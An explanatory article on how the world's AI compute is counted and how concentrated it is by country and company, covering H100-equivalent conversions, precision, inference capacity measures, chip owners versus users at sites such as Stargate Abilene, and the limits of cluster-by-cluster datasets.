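# Measuring how concentrated the world's AI compute is by country and company

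## What AI compute is and the ways it can belong to someone

AI compute is the total computing capacity of the specialized chips that train and run artificial intelligence systems. Companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on these chips and the data centers that house them, and researchers, investors and governments want to know who has how much. The most detailed public estimates come from Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps open datasets on chip sales, the companies that own the chips, and data centers. The estimates vary a good deal depending on what counts as having compute.

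### Chips, data centers and the companies around them

An AI chip is a processor designed to do an enormous number of simple multiplications and additions at the same time. These operations make up nearly all of a modern AI model's computation, and ordinary processors, though more versatile, are much slower at them. The best-known AI chips are Nvidia's data center GPUs (graphics processing units, named after the graphics chips they descend from), Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Huawei's Ascend. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* gives a price of $34,000 for Nvidia's H100, the flagship of 2022, and a power draw of around 1,000 watts for a single chip at full load, about as much as a microwave oven. Nvidia, Google and Amazon design their chips but do not make them. TSMC makes nearly all of them, mostly in Taiwan. Huawei has its own manufacturing chain because US export controls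 restrict its access to TSMC.

Frontier AI requires many chips. A cluster is a group of AI chips linked by a fast network so they can share a single job. Epoch AI defines an AI data center as one or more buildings that run AI hardware, are close together (as a rule of thumb, less than 10 km apart), and share a hardware owner or an operator. The buildings don't have to be on one network, so one data center can hold several clusters.

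AI chips are used both to train models and to run them. To train a model, a developer feeds it data and adjusts its internal numbers, often many billions of them, until its outputs improve. Training a large model takes thousands of chips running for weeks. Running the finished model to answer requests is called inference. A single answer takes little computation, but OpenAI serves around one billion people. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between inference and research and development, which includes training. A year earlier, research and development took the larger share. Most of that went to experiments, and only a minority to the final training runs of released models. Most AI chips can do both training and inference, so a count of chips does not show how they are used.

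Most of this hardware belongs to the hyperscalers, the largest operators of data centers: Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle. Epoch AI estimates that these five owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. All except Meta run large cloud businesses, which rent computing capacity to customers over the internet. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, are smaller companies whose main business is renting out AI chips.

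The companies the public associates with AI often rent their compute. Some developers of frontier models, such as Google DeepMind, are part of a hyperscaler. OpenAI and Anthropic are not, and they rent almost all the compute they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) lists Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as OpenAI's main suppliers, and Google and Amazon as Anthropic's. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) is the exception among the independent developers because it owns large data centers.

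### Why people count it

Chips are easier to count than anything else that goes into an AI model. People can copy algorithms and trained models, and skilled staff change employers, but a chip is in only one place at a time. Its sale leaves traces in the accounts of the seller and the buyer, and large installations need enough electricity and cooling to show up in building permits and satellite photographs.

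Epoch AI found in January 2026 that chips and the computing time to run them make up 54% to 62% of total spending at leading AI companies with a known breakdown of costs. Leaders of most of the major AI companies have said publicly that they want more chips than they can buy. A developer's access to compute therefore limits what it can attempt, and analysts use the distribution of compute as a rough guide to who can build frontier systems and offer them to many users. Governments act on the same reasoning. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and several governments impose extra requirements on models trained with more than a set amount of compute.

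The guide is rough for at least two reasons. Having the most compute does not mean having the best model, and a lot of AI compute isn't used for frontier AI. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers with the most compute together used less than half of the world's operational supply at the end of 2025. The rest probably goes to smaller language models, image and audio generation, biology, robotics, and recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements people see and may be the main reason a company with a large advertising business has so many AI chips.

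### How much there is and how fast it grows

Chips differ too much in computing power for a simple count to be very informative, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), which express each chip's peak rate of arithmetic as a multiple of one Nvidia H100's. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's cumulative total at more than 15 million H100e. Without counting servers or cooling, these chips would draw over 10 gigawatts at full load, around twice New York City's average consumption.

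By May 2026, the estimate was roughly 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025. Most of the increase came from the later cut-off date, since the same series shows about 16 million sold by the end of September 2025. The five largest designers had also shipped roughly 20 million physical chips by the end of 2025. The two totals match by coincidence, because many older chips worth a fraction of an H100 offset newer ones worth more than two. Nvidia accounted for about half of the chips but over 66% of the computing capacity, so chip counts can be a misleading measure of a designer's share of compute.

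These totals count delivered chips, which can wait months for a building, a rack or a power connection. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025 if installation takes one quarter, and only about 12 million if it takes two. With the shorter lag, the roughly 20 million sold by the end of 2025 would all have been running by the end of March 2026. The sales data cover only five designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) and include chips that owners have since retired. Neither limitation matters much while the stock grows this fast. The uncertainty in the estimates matters more, because most of the 90% intervals for a given chip in a given quarter span a factor of about two.

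Epoch AI reports that total available AI compute capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. More recently, in October 2026, it found that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. The lower figure does not show that growth of the world's stock has slowed by a quarter, because it measures additions to the stock rather than the stock itself. The two rates also cover different periods. The longer period includes 2023, when quarterly additions grew roughly sixfold after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

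The 3.3 figure is itself an approximation. Luke Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*, explains that Epoch AI fitted the trend to the quantities sold each quarter, so it is the growth rate of additions, used as the growth rate of the total. The two rates match once additions have grown at a steady pace for long enough, but they differ for a while when that pace changes.

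Epoch AI estimates that the stock of AI compute tripled in 2025 and that the year's additions were 2.7 times those of 2024. Tripling to 20 million H100e implies a starting stock of about 6.7 million and additions of about 13.3 million. If additions in 2026 are 2.5 times those of 2025, they will total about 33 million and bring the stock to about 53 million, 2.7 times its level at the start of the year. The stock's growth rate slows towards that of the additions, but with a lag.

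The 53 million figure is an extrapolation, not a count, but it fits the newest evidence on Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, where an analysis from November 2026 puts the growth in computing capacity at 2.6 times in a year. According to the same page, Broadcom, which supplies Google with TPUs, shipped about 2 million H100e of them in the third quarter of 2026 alone, more than OpenAI's entire fleet at the end of 2025.

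### What "whose compute is it?" can mean

The owner of AI compute is the company that holds the chips, the host is the country where they are located, and the user is the organization whose work runs on them, which may be the owner or a tenant. The location of the owner's headquarters also matters because a government has legal power over its own companies' property abroad as well as over whatever is on its soil. The chip supplier matters too, since a designer with few rivals can influence who gets the next batch.

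When a company like Meta runs its own models on its own chips in Ohio, the different ways of deciding who the compute belongs to mostly give the same answer. The distinctions matter for a site like the one in Abilene, Texas, the flagship of Stargate, a $500 billion data center program of OpenAI and its partners.

Abilene has eight buildings, each with room for up to 50,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to The Decoder, or about 400,000 chips in total. Epoch AI puts the site at 1.02 million H100e, which makes each Blackwell chip equivalent to about two and a half H100s. It ranks Abilene as the second-largest AI data center in the world by compute. A developer could use a million H100e to do dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at once. Press releases give the site's power as 1.2 gigawatts, while Epoch AI lists 824 megawatts. Both figures are reasonable, since the larger one includes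 cooling and other building loads and the smaller one is IT power, the electricity that the computing equipment draws.

Investors own the buildings. In October 2024, the data center developer Crusoe formed a $3.4 billion joint venture with the asset manager Blue Owl and the investment firm Primary Digital Infrastructure to build the first 200 megawatts on a campus of the energy company Lancium (Crusoe, 2024). A second phase brought the venture to $15 billion and the planned capacity to 1.2 gigawatts (Crusoe, 2025). Some of the money is debt. In *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl Funds on JV and Financing for Development of Abilene Data Center* (2025), the law firm Kirkland & Ellis describes a $2.3 billion construction loan that JPMorgan Chase arranged and says that an unnamed "Fortune 100 hyperscale tenant" had leased the whole project.

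The tenant is Oracle. The technology writer M.G. Siegler, drawing on press reports, writes that Oracle leases the site for 15 years, pays for the Nvidia chips inside it and rents those chips to OpenAI. Hemmadi (2025), in *Crusoe lands US$11.6B in financing for OpenAI's biggest data centre*, also reports that Oracle rents from Crusoe and that OpenAI buys processing power from Oracle. Siegler adds that OpenAI probably pays its rent mainly with money from the Japanese investor SoftBank.

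Epoch AI lists Oracle as the owner of the compute at Abilene, although Crusoe and Blue Owl also have a claim if a data center is treated as real estate. The costs suggest why Epoch AI's convention is better. Its *Methodology* assumes $26 billion of servers and networking for each gigawatt of IT power, against $12 billion for land, buildings and utility works. At 824 megawatts, that is about $21 billion for the hardware and $10 billion for the building. The joint venture's own figure of $15 billion is higher, but still less than the cost of the hardware. The chips also do the computing, so a building without them has no AI compute, and moving them to another building would not change how much compute they provide.

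The host country is the United States, where Oracle and OpenAI, the user, have their headquarters. Nvidia designed the chips, and TSMC made them.

### Why two correct estimates can name different leaders

Analysts can rank companies by the chips they own or by the chips they use. At the end of 2025, Abilene was only partly complete and had about 250,000 H100e. A ranking by ownership credits all of that to Oracle, while a ranking by use credits it to OpenAI and makes it about a seventh of OpenAI's total. Both rankings are correct, but adding Oracle's total from the first to OpenAI's total from the second counts every chip at Abilene twice.

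Which company ranks first worldwide depends on whether compute is counted by owner, user or supplier. Google owns the most, with about 5 million H100e, or roughly a quarter of the total, while OpenAI owns very little. Epoch AI's median estimates put OpenAI first by use, with 1.74 million H100e against 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, but the order is uncertain because the 90% intervals overlap (1.25 to 2.19 million for OpenAI and 1.0 to 2.5 million for DeepMind). Google's lead in ownership clearly does not carry over to DeepMind. About half of Google's machine learning compute goes to its cloud business, including outside customers, and DeepMind shares the other half with the rest of the company. Nvidia is the largest supplier, though it owns and uses little of the compute itself.

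At Abilene all the companies are at least American. Elsewhere the countries diverge as well, as they do at several of the sites for which Epoch AI records both an owner and a user:

| Site | Chip owner | Owner's home | Host | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | United States | United States | OpenAI |
| Stargate UAE (under construction) | G42 | United Arab Emirates | United Arab Emirates | OpenAI |
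| Start Campus, Sines | Nscale | United Kingdom | Portugal | Microsoft |
| Colossus 1, Memphis | SpaceXAI | United States | United States | Anthropic |

At Sines, in Portugal, a British neocloud owns chips that an American hyperscaler uses, so the site could be counted under Portugal, Britain or the United States. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) ranks countries by the systems located in them, but notes that location does not determine who uses a system, since many are open to remote customers through the cloud.

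National shares are easy to misread for the same reason. About 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States, according to Epoch AI's work with customs records. This figure counts chips by location, so it includes chips in Texas whoever owns them. It is close to the 71% share of the five hyperscalers, which are all American, but that share includes Oracle's chips on the Indonesian island of Batam and leaves out those of every other American company.

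Use can also change much faster than anything else in the table. Musk's company trained its own models on Colossus 1 until Anthropic, a direct competitor, agreed in the spring of 2026 to rent the whole data center, roughly 300,000 H100e. The chips stayed in place and kept the same owner. At Abilene, Crusoe is building an expansion, and Epoch AI lists Microsoft as both owner and user of the new part, so the site will soon be partly Oracle's and partly Microsoft's.

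Analysts rarely know this much about a site. Epoch AI had six separate sources on Abilene's power capacity alone, and the press mentions Abilene constantly. For many other data centers, analysts can work out the power from the cooling equipment in satellite images, and then the likely number of chips. But the images don't show who has rented the chips, and the rental contracts are often secret. Epoch AI's table leaves both the owner and the user blank for some of the largest sites, including the DayOne campus at Nusajaya in Malaysia, which has close to half a million H100e.

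## Converting different chips into one unit

An analyst needs a common unit to add Oracle's Nvidia chips at Abilene to Google's TPUs or Huawei's Ascends. Most public estimates use the H100-equivalent, which measures a chip by its top arithmetic speed. This unit is easy to calculate and works reasonably well for comparing how much training different fleets could do, but it works badly for inference. The choice of number format can also change the measured gap between two countries by more than half.

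### The H100-equivalent

For one model of chip, the formula is:

H100e = number of chips × (peak dense 8-bit operations per second ÷ 1,979 trillion)

To convert a number of chips into H100 equivalents (H100e), an analyst multiplies it by the chip's speed and divides by the H100's speed. For a mixed fleet, the analyst does this for each chip model and adds up the results. Epoch AI gives the example of Google's TPUv7, which can perform about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them come to 2.3 million H100e. Amazon's Trainium2 has a peak of 1,299 trillion operations per second, which makes each one equivalent to about 0.66 of an H100.

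"Peak" speed assumes that every arithmetic unit is busy all the time, which no real program achieves. "Dense" speed assumes that the chip performs every multiplication. Nvidia's chips can skip half of them if the model's numbers contain zeros in a particular pattern, and the company's brochures often list the doubled speed that results (3,958 trillion operations per second for the H100), but few developers use this shortcut. An analyst who compares one chip's dense speed with another's doubled speed gets a conversion factor that is wrong by a factor of two.

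The speeds in Epoch AI's *Machine learning hardware* database come from manufacturers' datasheets, so the conversion is easy to check. The conversion factor for a given chip is far more certain than the number of those chips in a fleet. But the datasheet speeds are those a chip could reach in ideal conditions.

### Precision

A chip can store numbers at higher or lower precision by using more or fewer bits for each. An 8-bit number is less precise than a 16-bit one, but it takes half the memory, and most recent AI chips process 8-bit numbers twice as fast. The H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 1,979 trillion at 8. Developers have moved to lower precision as they learned to train and run models that way without losing much quality. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, training shifted from 32-bit to 16-bit and partly to 8-bit numbers between 2019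 and early 2025.

For chips with no 8-bit mode, Epoch AI divides the chip's 16-bit speed by the H100's 8-bit speed. Nvidia's V100, released in 2017, does 125 trillion 16-bit operations per second. That is about an eighth of an H100's 16-bit speed, but the V100 counts as only a sixteenth of an H100e. The A100, released in 2020, is twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, like the H100, so it is worth 0.32 of an H100 either way. Epoch AI's method is fair for work that can run at 8 bits, because the V100 would have to do that work at its 16-bit speed, but it undervalues the V100 by half for 16-bit work.

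Summit, a US government machine with 27,648 V100s, was the leading AI supercomputer in 2019. By March 2025 the leader was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 H100s and H200s. Colossus had about seven times as many chips as Summit and over 50 times the performance at 16-bit precision. Measured in H100 equivalents (H100e), it was about 115 times as large.

Precision also matters for comparisons between countries. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* covers a sample of large systems as of March 2025, and its figures put the American lead over China at anything from 4.8 to 7.7 times:

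| Measure | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents | 850,000 | 110,000 | 7.7 to 1 |
| 16-bit operations per second | 9.1 × 10²⁰ | 1.9 × 10²⁰ | 4.8 to 1 |
| Share of total performance | 75% | 15% | 5 to 1 |

The percentages fit the 16-bit row. If the American share stays at 75%, the ratio in H100e would give China just under 10% rather than 15%, a drop of about a third. The United States leads by a wide margin with either unit.

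The fallback for older chips can produce this gap. A chip that is no faster at 8 bits than at 16 counts for half as much when the unit changes from 16-bit operations to H100e. If such chips make up a larger share of Chinese systems than of American ones, China's total shrinks by a larger proportion. If every Chinese chip counted for half as much and no American chip changed, the ratio would rise from 4.8 to 9.6, so 7.7 is within the possible range.

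The mix of chips would have to be very lopsided to explain the difference, though. China's 16-bit total equals about 190,000 H100s at 989 trillion operations per second each. To bring that down to 110,000, roughly 85% of Chinese capacity would have to be on chips with no 8-bit speedup, against about 15% of American capacity. The Chinese share seems too high, because two common chips in China, the A100 and Huawei's Ascend 910B, do run faster at 8 bits. However, they do so only with whole numbers (the INT8 format), not with FP8, the floating-point format that the H100 added. An analyst who counted only FP8 would treat both chips as having no 8-bit mode and halve their value in H100s. Epoch AI's current formula accepts either format. Rounding or gaps in the data on particular systems could also account for some of the difference.

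US export rules use total processing performance (TPP), which avoids the sudden halving. TPP is a chip's operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number, taking the highest result across the precisions the chip supports. An H100 scores about the same at 8 bits as at 16, and a V100 scores an eighth as much as an H100. Epoch AI itself uses TPP to calculate performance per dollar.

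The same problem is now coming up with 4-bit numbers, which Nvidia's Blackwell chips can calculate with and the H100 can't. The hardware figures in Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) imply that one GB300, a late Blackwell model, does 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second. That is 7.6 times the H100's best 8-bit speed, yet a GB300 counts as only about 2.5 H100e. As more inference moves to 4 bits, H100e will increasingly understate the capacity of the newest fleets.

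### What peak arithmetic leaves out

H100e doesn't account for memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip receives data from its memory. Bandwidth matters because a chip can't multiply numbers until they arrive. The H200 has the same arithmetic circuits as the H100 and about 40% more bandwidth, but it still counts as exactly one H100e. The H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to stay within the export limits of the time, is a more extreme case. It has about one seventh of the H100's computing power but slightly more bandwidth, and the two chips run at comparable speeds on some inference work.

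A language model answers a request in two stages. It first processes the whole prompt at once (prefill), then generates the answer one token, meaning a word or part of a word, at a time (decoding). At every decoding step, the hardware has to read the model's weights, the numbers set during training, from memory again.

Epoch AI estimated processing times for Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model with a trillion weights, on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. It assumed that each stage takes as long as the slower of its two parts, arithmetic and data movement. At 4 bits each, the weights take up 500 gigabytes, and the rack needs about 0.9 milliseconds to read them once. For a single request with an 8,000-token prompt and a 1,000-token answer, processing the prompt (prefill) takes around one millisecond, because the arithmetic and reading the weights each take about that long and can overlap. With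 more requests at once, the arithmetic in prefill soon takes longer than the data movement. Generating the answer (decoding) takes close to 870 milliseconds, nearly all of it spent reading memory while the arithmetic circuits sit mostly idle.

Operators get around this by serving many requests together, so that one reading of the weights produces a token for each request. In the same calculation, the rack has to handle around 870 requests at once before arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. Throughput also falls sharply as prompts get longer. Epoch AI estimates that the roughly 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could together produce 20 billion tokens per second with prompts of 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million with prompts of 128,000 tokens.

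Real systems also perform below their datasheet figures. When Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 test runs of a closely related Kimi model, it found that the chips achieved about 65% of their peak arithmetic and 30% of their peak bandwidth. Accounting for this cut the rack's estimated output by more than a third. In training, well-tuned jobs typically use 35% to 50% of the peak, and badly tuned ones as little as 10% to 20%. If every owner lost the same fraction, shares of the world total would not change, but a company with skilled engineers gets more out of each H100e than one without.

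Networking matters because large models run across many chips, which have to exchange results constantly. Wing VC's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* (2026) cites measurements by the research firm SemiAnalysis of Nvidia's B200 chip running the model DeepSeek R1. Each B200 produced 941 tokens per second in an ordinary eight-chip server and 4,130 in a rack that links 72 chips, but its H100e value is the same in both.

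Software can make even more difference. According to Wing VC, AMD's MI355X served the model Qwen3.5 at 192 tokens per second per chip in February 2026 and at 3,660 in May, after three changes to an open-source program for running models. The nineteenfold gain reflects how poor the February software was more than it reflects the chip. Nvidia's software was more mature to begin with, but the company still reported a 2.7-fold improvement on one benchmark in six months on unchanged hardware, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs*. Such improvements spread quickly to everyone with the same chips, so they are a poor basis for ranking owners, though they do affect comparisons between Nvidia's chips and their rivals.

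Counting memory bandwidth instead of arithmetic would not solve the problem, because nearly all the published figures describe high-bandwidth memory, which sits in separate stacks beside the processor. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* points out that the chip designer Groq puts memory directly on the processor and uses no high-bandwidth memory. Its chip would therefore count as zero, although it moves 150 terabytes of data per second, more than ten times as much as a B200.

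H100e is a better guide for training than for generating text. Training processes long stretches of text in parallel, much as prefill does, so arithmetic is more often the limit. The exception is reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks and has to generate a great deal of text.

### The Inference Performance Index

In November 2026, Epoch AI introduced a separate measure for inference. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) compares chips by their memory and the links between them as well as their arithmetic. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026), Li holds the workload fixed, models how much of it each type of chip could serve, and expresses the result in GB300-equivalents rather than operations per second.

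The workloads are agentic, meaning a model works through a task in many steps, calling other software and rereading a long and growing record of what it has done. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that such work now dominates the traffic on commercial inference systems. Peak arithmetic speed is least informative for this kind of work because it needs a lot of memory.

The results differ from H100e by an order of magnitude. Li estimates that a GB300 has about 25 times the inference capacity of an H100 on these workloads, although its 8-bit speed is only 2.5 times as high. The index also gives different values to chips that count equally in H100e. A GB300 in a 72-chip rack has about 1.9 times the capacity of a B300 in an eight-chip server, although both use the same generation of silicon.

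Measuring chips by their performance on agentic inference instead of in H100e can reverse a ranking. Suppose one company owns a million H100s and another owns 200,000 GB300s. The first has twice as much compute in H100e, 1 million against 500,000, but the second has five times as much capacity for agentic inference, because its chips can do the work of 5 million H100s. Companies that bought most of their chips in 2025 and 2026, and countries where anyone can buy Nvidia's latest chips, therefore probably have a larger share of the world's inference capacity than of its H100e.

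The same effect shows up in the world total. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026) combined the index with Epoch AI's chip sales data and found that agentic inference capacity grew 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6 times. The ratio of the two implies that the average H100e could do almost 1.8 times as much agentic work at the end of the year as at the start.

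In May, Epoch AI had reached a different conclusion. It found that memory bandwidth was growing by a factor of 4.1 a year and arithmetic capacity by 3.4, but that inference capacity for a fixed model and prompt length would grow only as fast as the slower of the two. One likely reason for the difference is that the May calculation assumed all the chips were already in 72-chip racks, so it left out any gain from moving from eight-chip servers to those racks.

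The 25-fold figure is also specific to the workload. Even on one machine, capacity depends on how fast each user expects an answer. Nexithon Technologies gives results that the benchmarking body MLCommons published in November for Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack, the successor to the Blackwell racks. With 1,536 requests at once, the system produced nearly 49,000 tokens per second, but each user got 32 tokens per second and one in ten waited more than nine seconds for the first token. With five requests at once, each user got 161 tokens per second and the total fell to about 800. Both results are fair descriptions of the hardware, so a modeler has to choose a point between them, and some chips do better at one end of that range than at the other.

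EPCC's *TEAS Bench* (2026), from a university team in Edinburgh and London, announces a benchmark that maps cost, speed and accuracy for different chips and models. It doesn't combine these into a single number, on the grounds that the cheapest chip is rarely the fastest. This is more useful to buyers than an index, but it doesn't help much with measuring concentration, because calculating shares of total compute requires one number per chip. H100e remains the usual choice partly because analysts can calculate it for any chip with a datasheet. The index is better for estimating who could serve the most AI agents, provided that its workloads resemble real ones.

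### Chips, dollars and megawatts

Analysts also count compute in units that have nothing to do with speed. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* gives several of them for Colossus as it stood in March 2025, along with how fast each has grown for the world's leading systems since 2019:

| Unit | Colossus, March 2025 | Growth per year, leading systems | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 200,000 | 1.6 times | How many chips did factories make, or cross a border? |
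| 16-bit operations per second | 2.0 × 10²⁰ | 2.5 times | How large a model could the owner train? |
| Hardware cost | $7 billion | 1.9 times | Who can afford to compete, and which suppliers get the money? |
| Power | 300 MW | 2.0 times | Which sites and power grids can support it? |

Chip counts are closest to the physical evidence, since factories and customs officers handle chips, but they become a poor measure of computing capacity when the mix of chips changes. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom's shipments of TPUs to Google rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, to roughly 800,000 chips, while the computing capacity of those shipments doubled because the newer TPUs are more powerful.

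Spending in dollars can be taken from companies' audited accounts, but a dollar buys more compute over time. Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar spent on AI chips has grown by 49% a year since 2023, after inflation. It hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A company that spent early therefore has less compute than its total spending suggests. Prices also differ between buyers. Google designs its own chips and doesn't pay Nvidia's profit margin on them, so a ranking by spending would put it too low.

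Megawatts are useful because power use is hard to hide and developers often announce only a site's power. Megawatts too understate growth in compute, since newer chips do more with each watt. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's fleet grew from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, a little under tenfold. Measured in H100e, it grew about 17-fold.

A power figure is also ambiguous unless we know what it covers. Chip power covers the AI chips alone and is usually based on thermal design power, roughly the most a chip can draw for a sustained period. IT power adds the rest of the computing equipment, such as ordinary processors, storage and network switches. Facility power adds cooling, losses in electrical equipment and other building needs. Epoch AI uses chip power in its ownership data and notes that a whole data center draws roughly twice as much. Colossus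 fits this ratio. An H100 has a thermal design power of 700 watts (newer chips draw 1,000 or more), so 200,000 of them come to 140 megawatts, a little under half of the site's 300 megawatts.

Chip power, IT power and facility power are further apart at Abilene. The site's full complement of 400,000 GB200 chips, rated at 1,200 watts each, has a chip power of around 480 megawatts. Its IT power is 824 megawatts, and its advertised facility power is 1.2 gigawatts. Treating the advertised figure as chip power and dividing it by 1,200 watts would give a million chips, two and a half times as many as the buildings can hold.

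## Counting known clusters and data centers one by one

Once an analyst has chosen a unit, the most direct way to count AI compute is to list the sites that have it. Each entry records a site's chips, power, owner and location, and the analyst adds up the entries to get totals by country and company. The evidence comes from press releases, papers on model training, building permits and satellite images. Readers can check each entry, but the totals leave out any site that nobody has announced or photographed.

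### Why the Top500 list can't do the job

The Top500 list has ranked supercomputers since 1993 by how fast they solve linear equations in a test called LINPACK. Participation is voluntary. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* notes that cloud companies own many of the largest AI systems but gain little from a test that ties up a machine they could use to train models or serve customers. Chinese owners stopped submitting systems in 2022, presumably to avoid US scrutiny and sanctions.

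LINPACK is also the wrong test for AI because it uses 64-bit numbers, while modern AI models mostly use numbers of 16 bits or fewer. Microsoft's Eagle is only about 1.3 times as fast as Japan's Fugaku on LINPACK, but nearly seven times as fast at 8 bits, because Fugaku has no GPUs or similar chips.

### The first large dataset of AI supercomputers

Konstantin Pilz and three colleagues built their own list of clusters for *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, published in April 2025. They ran Google searches for phrases such as "AI supercomputer" and "H100 cluster", one 12-day window at a time, from January 2019 to March 2025. From the more than 20,000 web pages they found, OpenAI's GPT-4o extracted the names and chip counts of about 2,500 possible systems, and people then checked the results. The team added machines from the Top500, from Epoch AI's records of notable AI models and from a website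 that lists GPUs for rent. Two Chinese-language analysts searched separately for systems in China and Hong Kong.

Pilz and colleagues define an AI supercomputer as a system of AI chips on one continuous campus that, when it opened, had at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading system at the time. The threshold rises as the leading system improves. It was below 1,000 H100e until August 2024 and had reached 2,000 by March 2025, so a cluster of 1,500 H100s would have qualified if it opened in the summer of 2024 but not if it opened the following spring.

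The team cut the full dataset from 825 entries to 470 by removing 99 that were too small or otherwise outside the definition, 92 possible duplicates, 36 that might not be single systems, 15 whose existence was too uncertain and 113 that were only planned.

In this sample, the American share of performance rose slightly, from about 70% at the start of 2019 to 75% in March 2025. China's rose from about 20% to 40% at the start of 2022, then fell to 15%. Ownership changed more. Companies' share rose from less than 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the share of governments and universities fell from about 60% to 15%. By 2025, the largest public machine, El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, had 22% of the performance of xAI's Colossus.

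### Uneven coverage

All these percentages come from a small part of the world's AI compute. Pilz and colleagues estimate that they captured 10% to 20% of it. One of their checks compares the 1.2 million chips in the dataset with public estimates of how many chips manufacturers had made, which add up to between 9.6 and 13.1 million. Another compares the dataset with the number of chips that companies reportedly had at the end of 2024:

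| Company | Chips it reportedly had | Chips in the dataset | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 350,000 | 149,000 | 43% |
| Microsoft | 475,000–855,000 | 118,000 | 14–25% |
| Google (H100s only) | 170,000 | 8,000 | 5% |
| ByteDance | 310,000 | 8,000 | 3% |
| Amazon | 200,000 | 0 | 0% |
| Apple | 180,000 | 0 | 0% |

The reported figures are rough, and those for Google and Amazon cover only 2024. Amazon's coverage of zero depends on a judgment call. The company announced clusters of 20,000 H100s in 2023 but didn't say whether each was on one campus, so the team left them out. Including 20,000 chips would raise Amazon's coverage to 10%, the figure given elsewhere in the paper.

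Coverage of Google's own chips was no better. The dataset includes 95,000 TPUs, less than 4% of the 4 million or more that Google had probably made. Nvidia and AMD want publicity for their customers' large systems because it helps them sell more chips. Google wasn't selling TPUs, so it had little reason to announce more than a few large installations.

Such large differences in coverage can reverse the ranking of two companies. Suppose company A owns 400,000 chips and has published details of half of them, while company B owns a million identical chips and has published details of a tenth. The dataset then includes 200,000 chips for A and 100,000 for B. A appears to be twice as large as B, although B has two and a half times as many chips as A.

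Correcting for overall coverage doesn't help, because it scales both companies' counts equally. The dataset has 300,000 of their 1.4 million chips, or 21%, and dividing both counts by 0.21 puts A at about 930,000 and B at about 470,000. The analyst would need each company's own coverage rate, but calculating that requires the company's true total, and anyone who knows the true totals can rank the companies without the dataset.

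Something similar happens in the real data. Meta has more chips than Microsoft in the dataset, although even the lowest outside estimate for Microsoft is well above Meta's total. Pilz and colleagues therefore declined to compare individual companies or types of chip.

The researchers were more confident about countries because they could check the Chinese total. The market research firm IDC had estimated China's 16-bit computing capacity for each year, and the dataset captured between 10% and 20% of it from 2020 to 2024, similar to its coverage of the world as a whole. This is reassuring, but that range still allows a twofold difference in coverage. If the dataset had 20% of China's compute and 10% of everyone else's, China's true share would be about 8% rather than the dataset's 15%. If the rates were reversed, it would be 26%. The United States would still lead with about 65% in the second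 case, but China's exact share remains uncertain.

The trend in China's share is weaker evidence. Coverage of China doubled from 10% at the end of 2023 to 20% at the end of 2024. As a result, Chinese capacity grew 3.5-fold that year in the dataset but only 1.7-fold by IDC's count. Pilz and colleagues were unsure whether China's 2022 peak was real. Single entries can also greatly affect the totals. Colossus alone accounts for about a sixth of the performance in the dataset, more than all Chinese systems combined. Without it, the American share would drop from 75% to 70%.

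The finding about companies and governments is more reliable because the dataset is probably biased against it. Governments publish more about their machines than companies do, so the dataset probably understates the share that is privately owned.

### Deciding what counts as one system

The campus definition was a compromise. Counting single buildings would split Abilene into eight systems, and a distance limit would require exact locations, which the team mostly didn't have. In principle, the best definition would be any set of chips that can train a large model together, but applying it requires network details that companies almost never publish. Google DeepMind and OpenAI have both trained models on chips at several campuses at once, so a single training run could use more compute than the largest campus has. The definition matters less for national totals than for a ranking of the largest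 systems, although a strict rule also leaves existing chips out of the count, as it did with Amazon's.

Duplicates arise when sources describe the same machine under different names. The team excluded any entry with more than about a 25% chance of being a duplicate, which probably removed some genuine systems too. Newer data can also contain duplicates. A table that Epoch AI published in June 2026 includes a site called "TEST for cooling quantities", with the same dates and capacities as Google's data center in Omaha, so adding up the whole table would count Omaha's 140,000 H100e twice.

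Planned systems can distort a total far more. The dataset had 830,000 H100s and H200s in systems confirmed as operational and another 920,000 H100s in planned ones, so including the planned systems would have more than doubled the total.

Opening dates are also uncertain. Pilz and colleagues usually used the date a system was first reported to exist, which they expect to be a few weeks to a few months late. When a fleet is growing by a factor of 3.3 each year, a three-month delay makes it look about a quarter smaller than it is.

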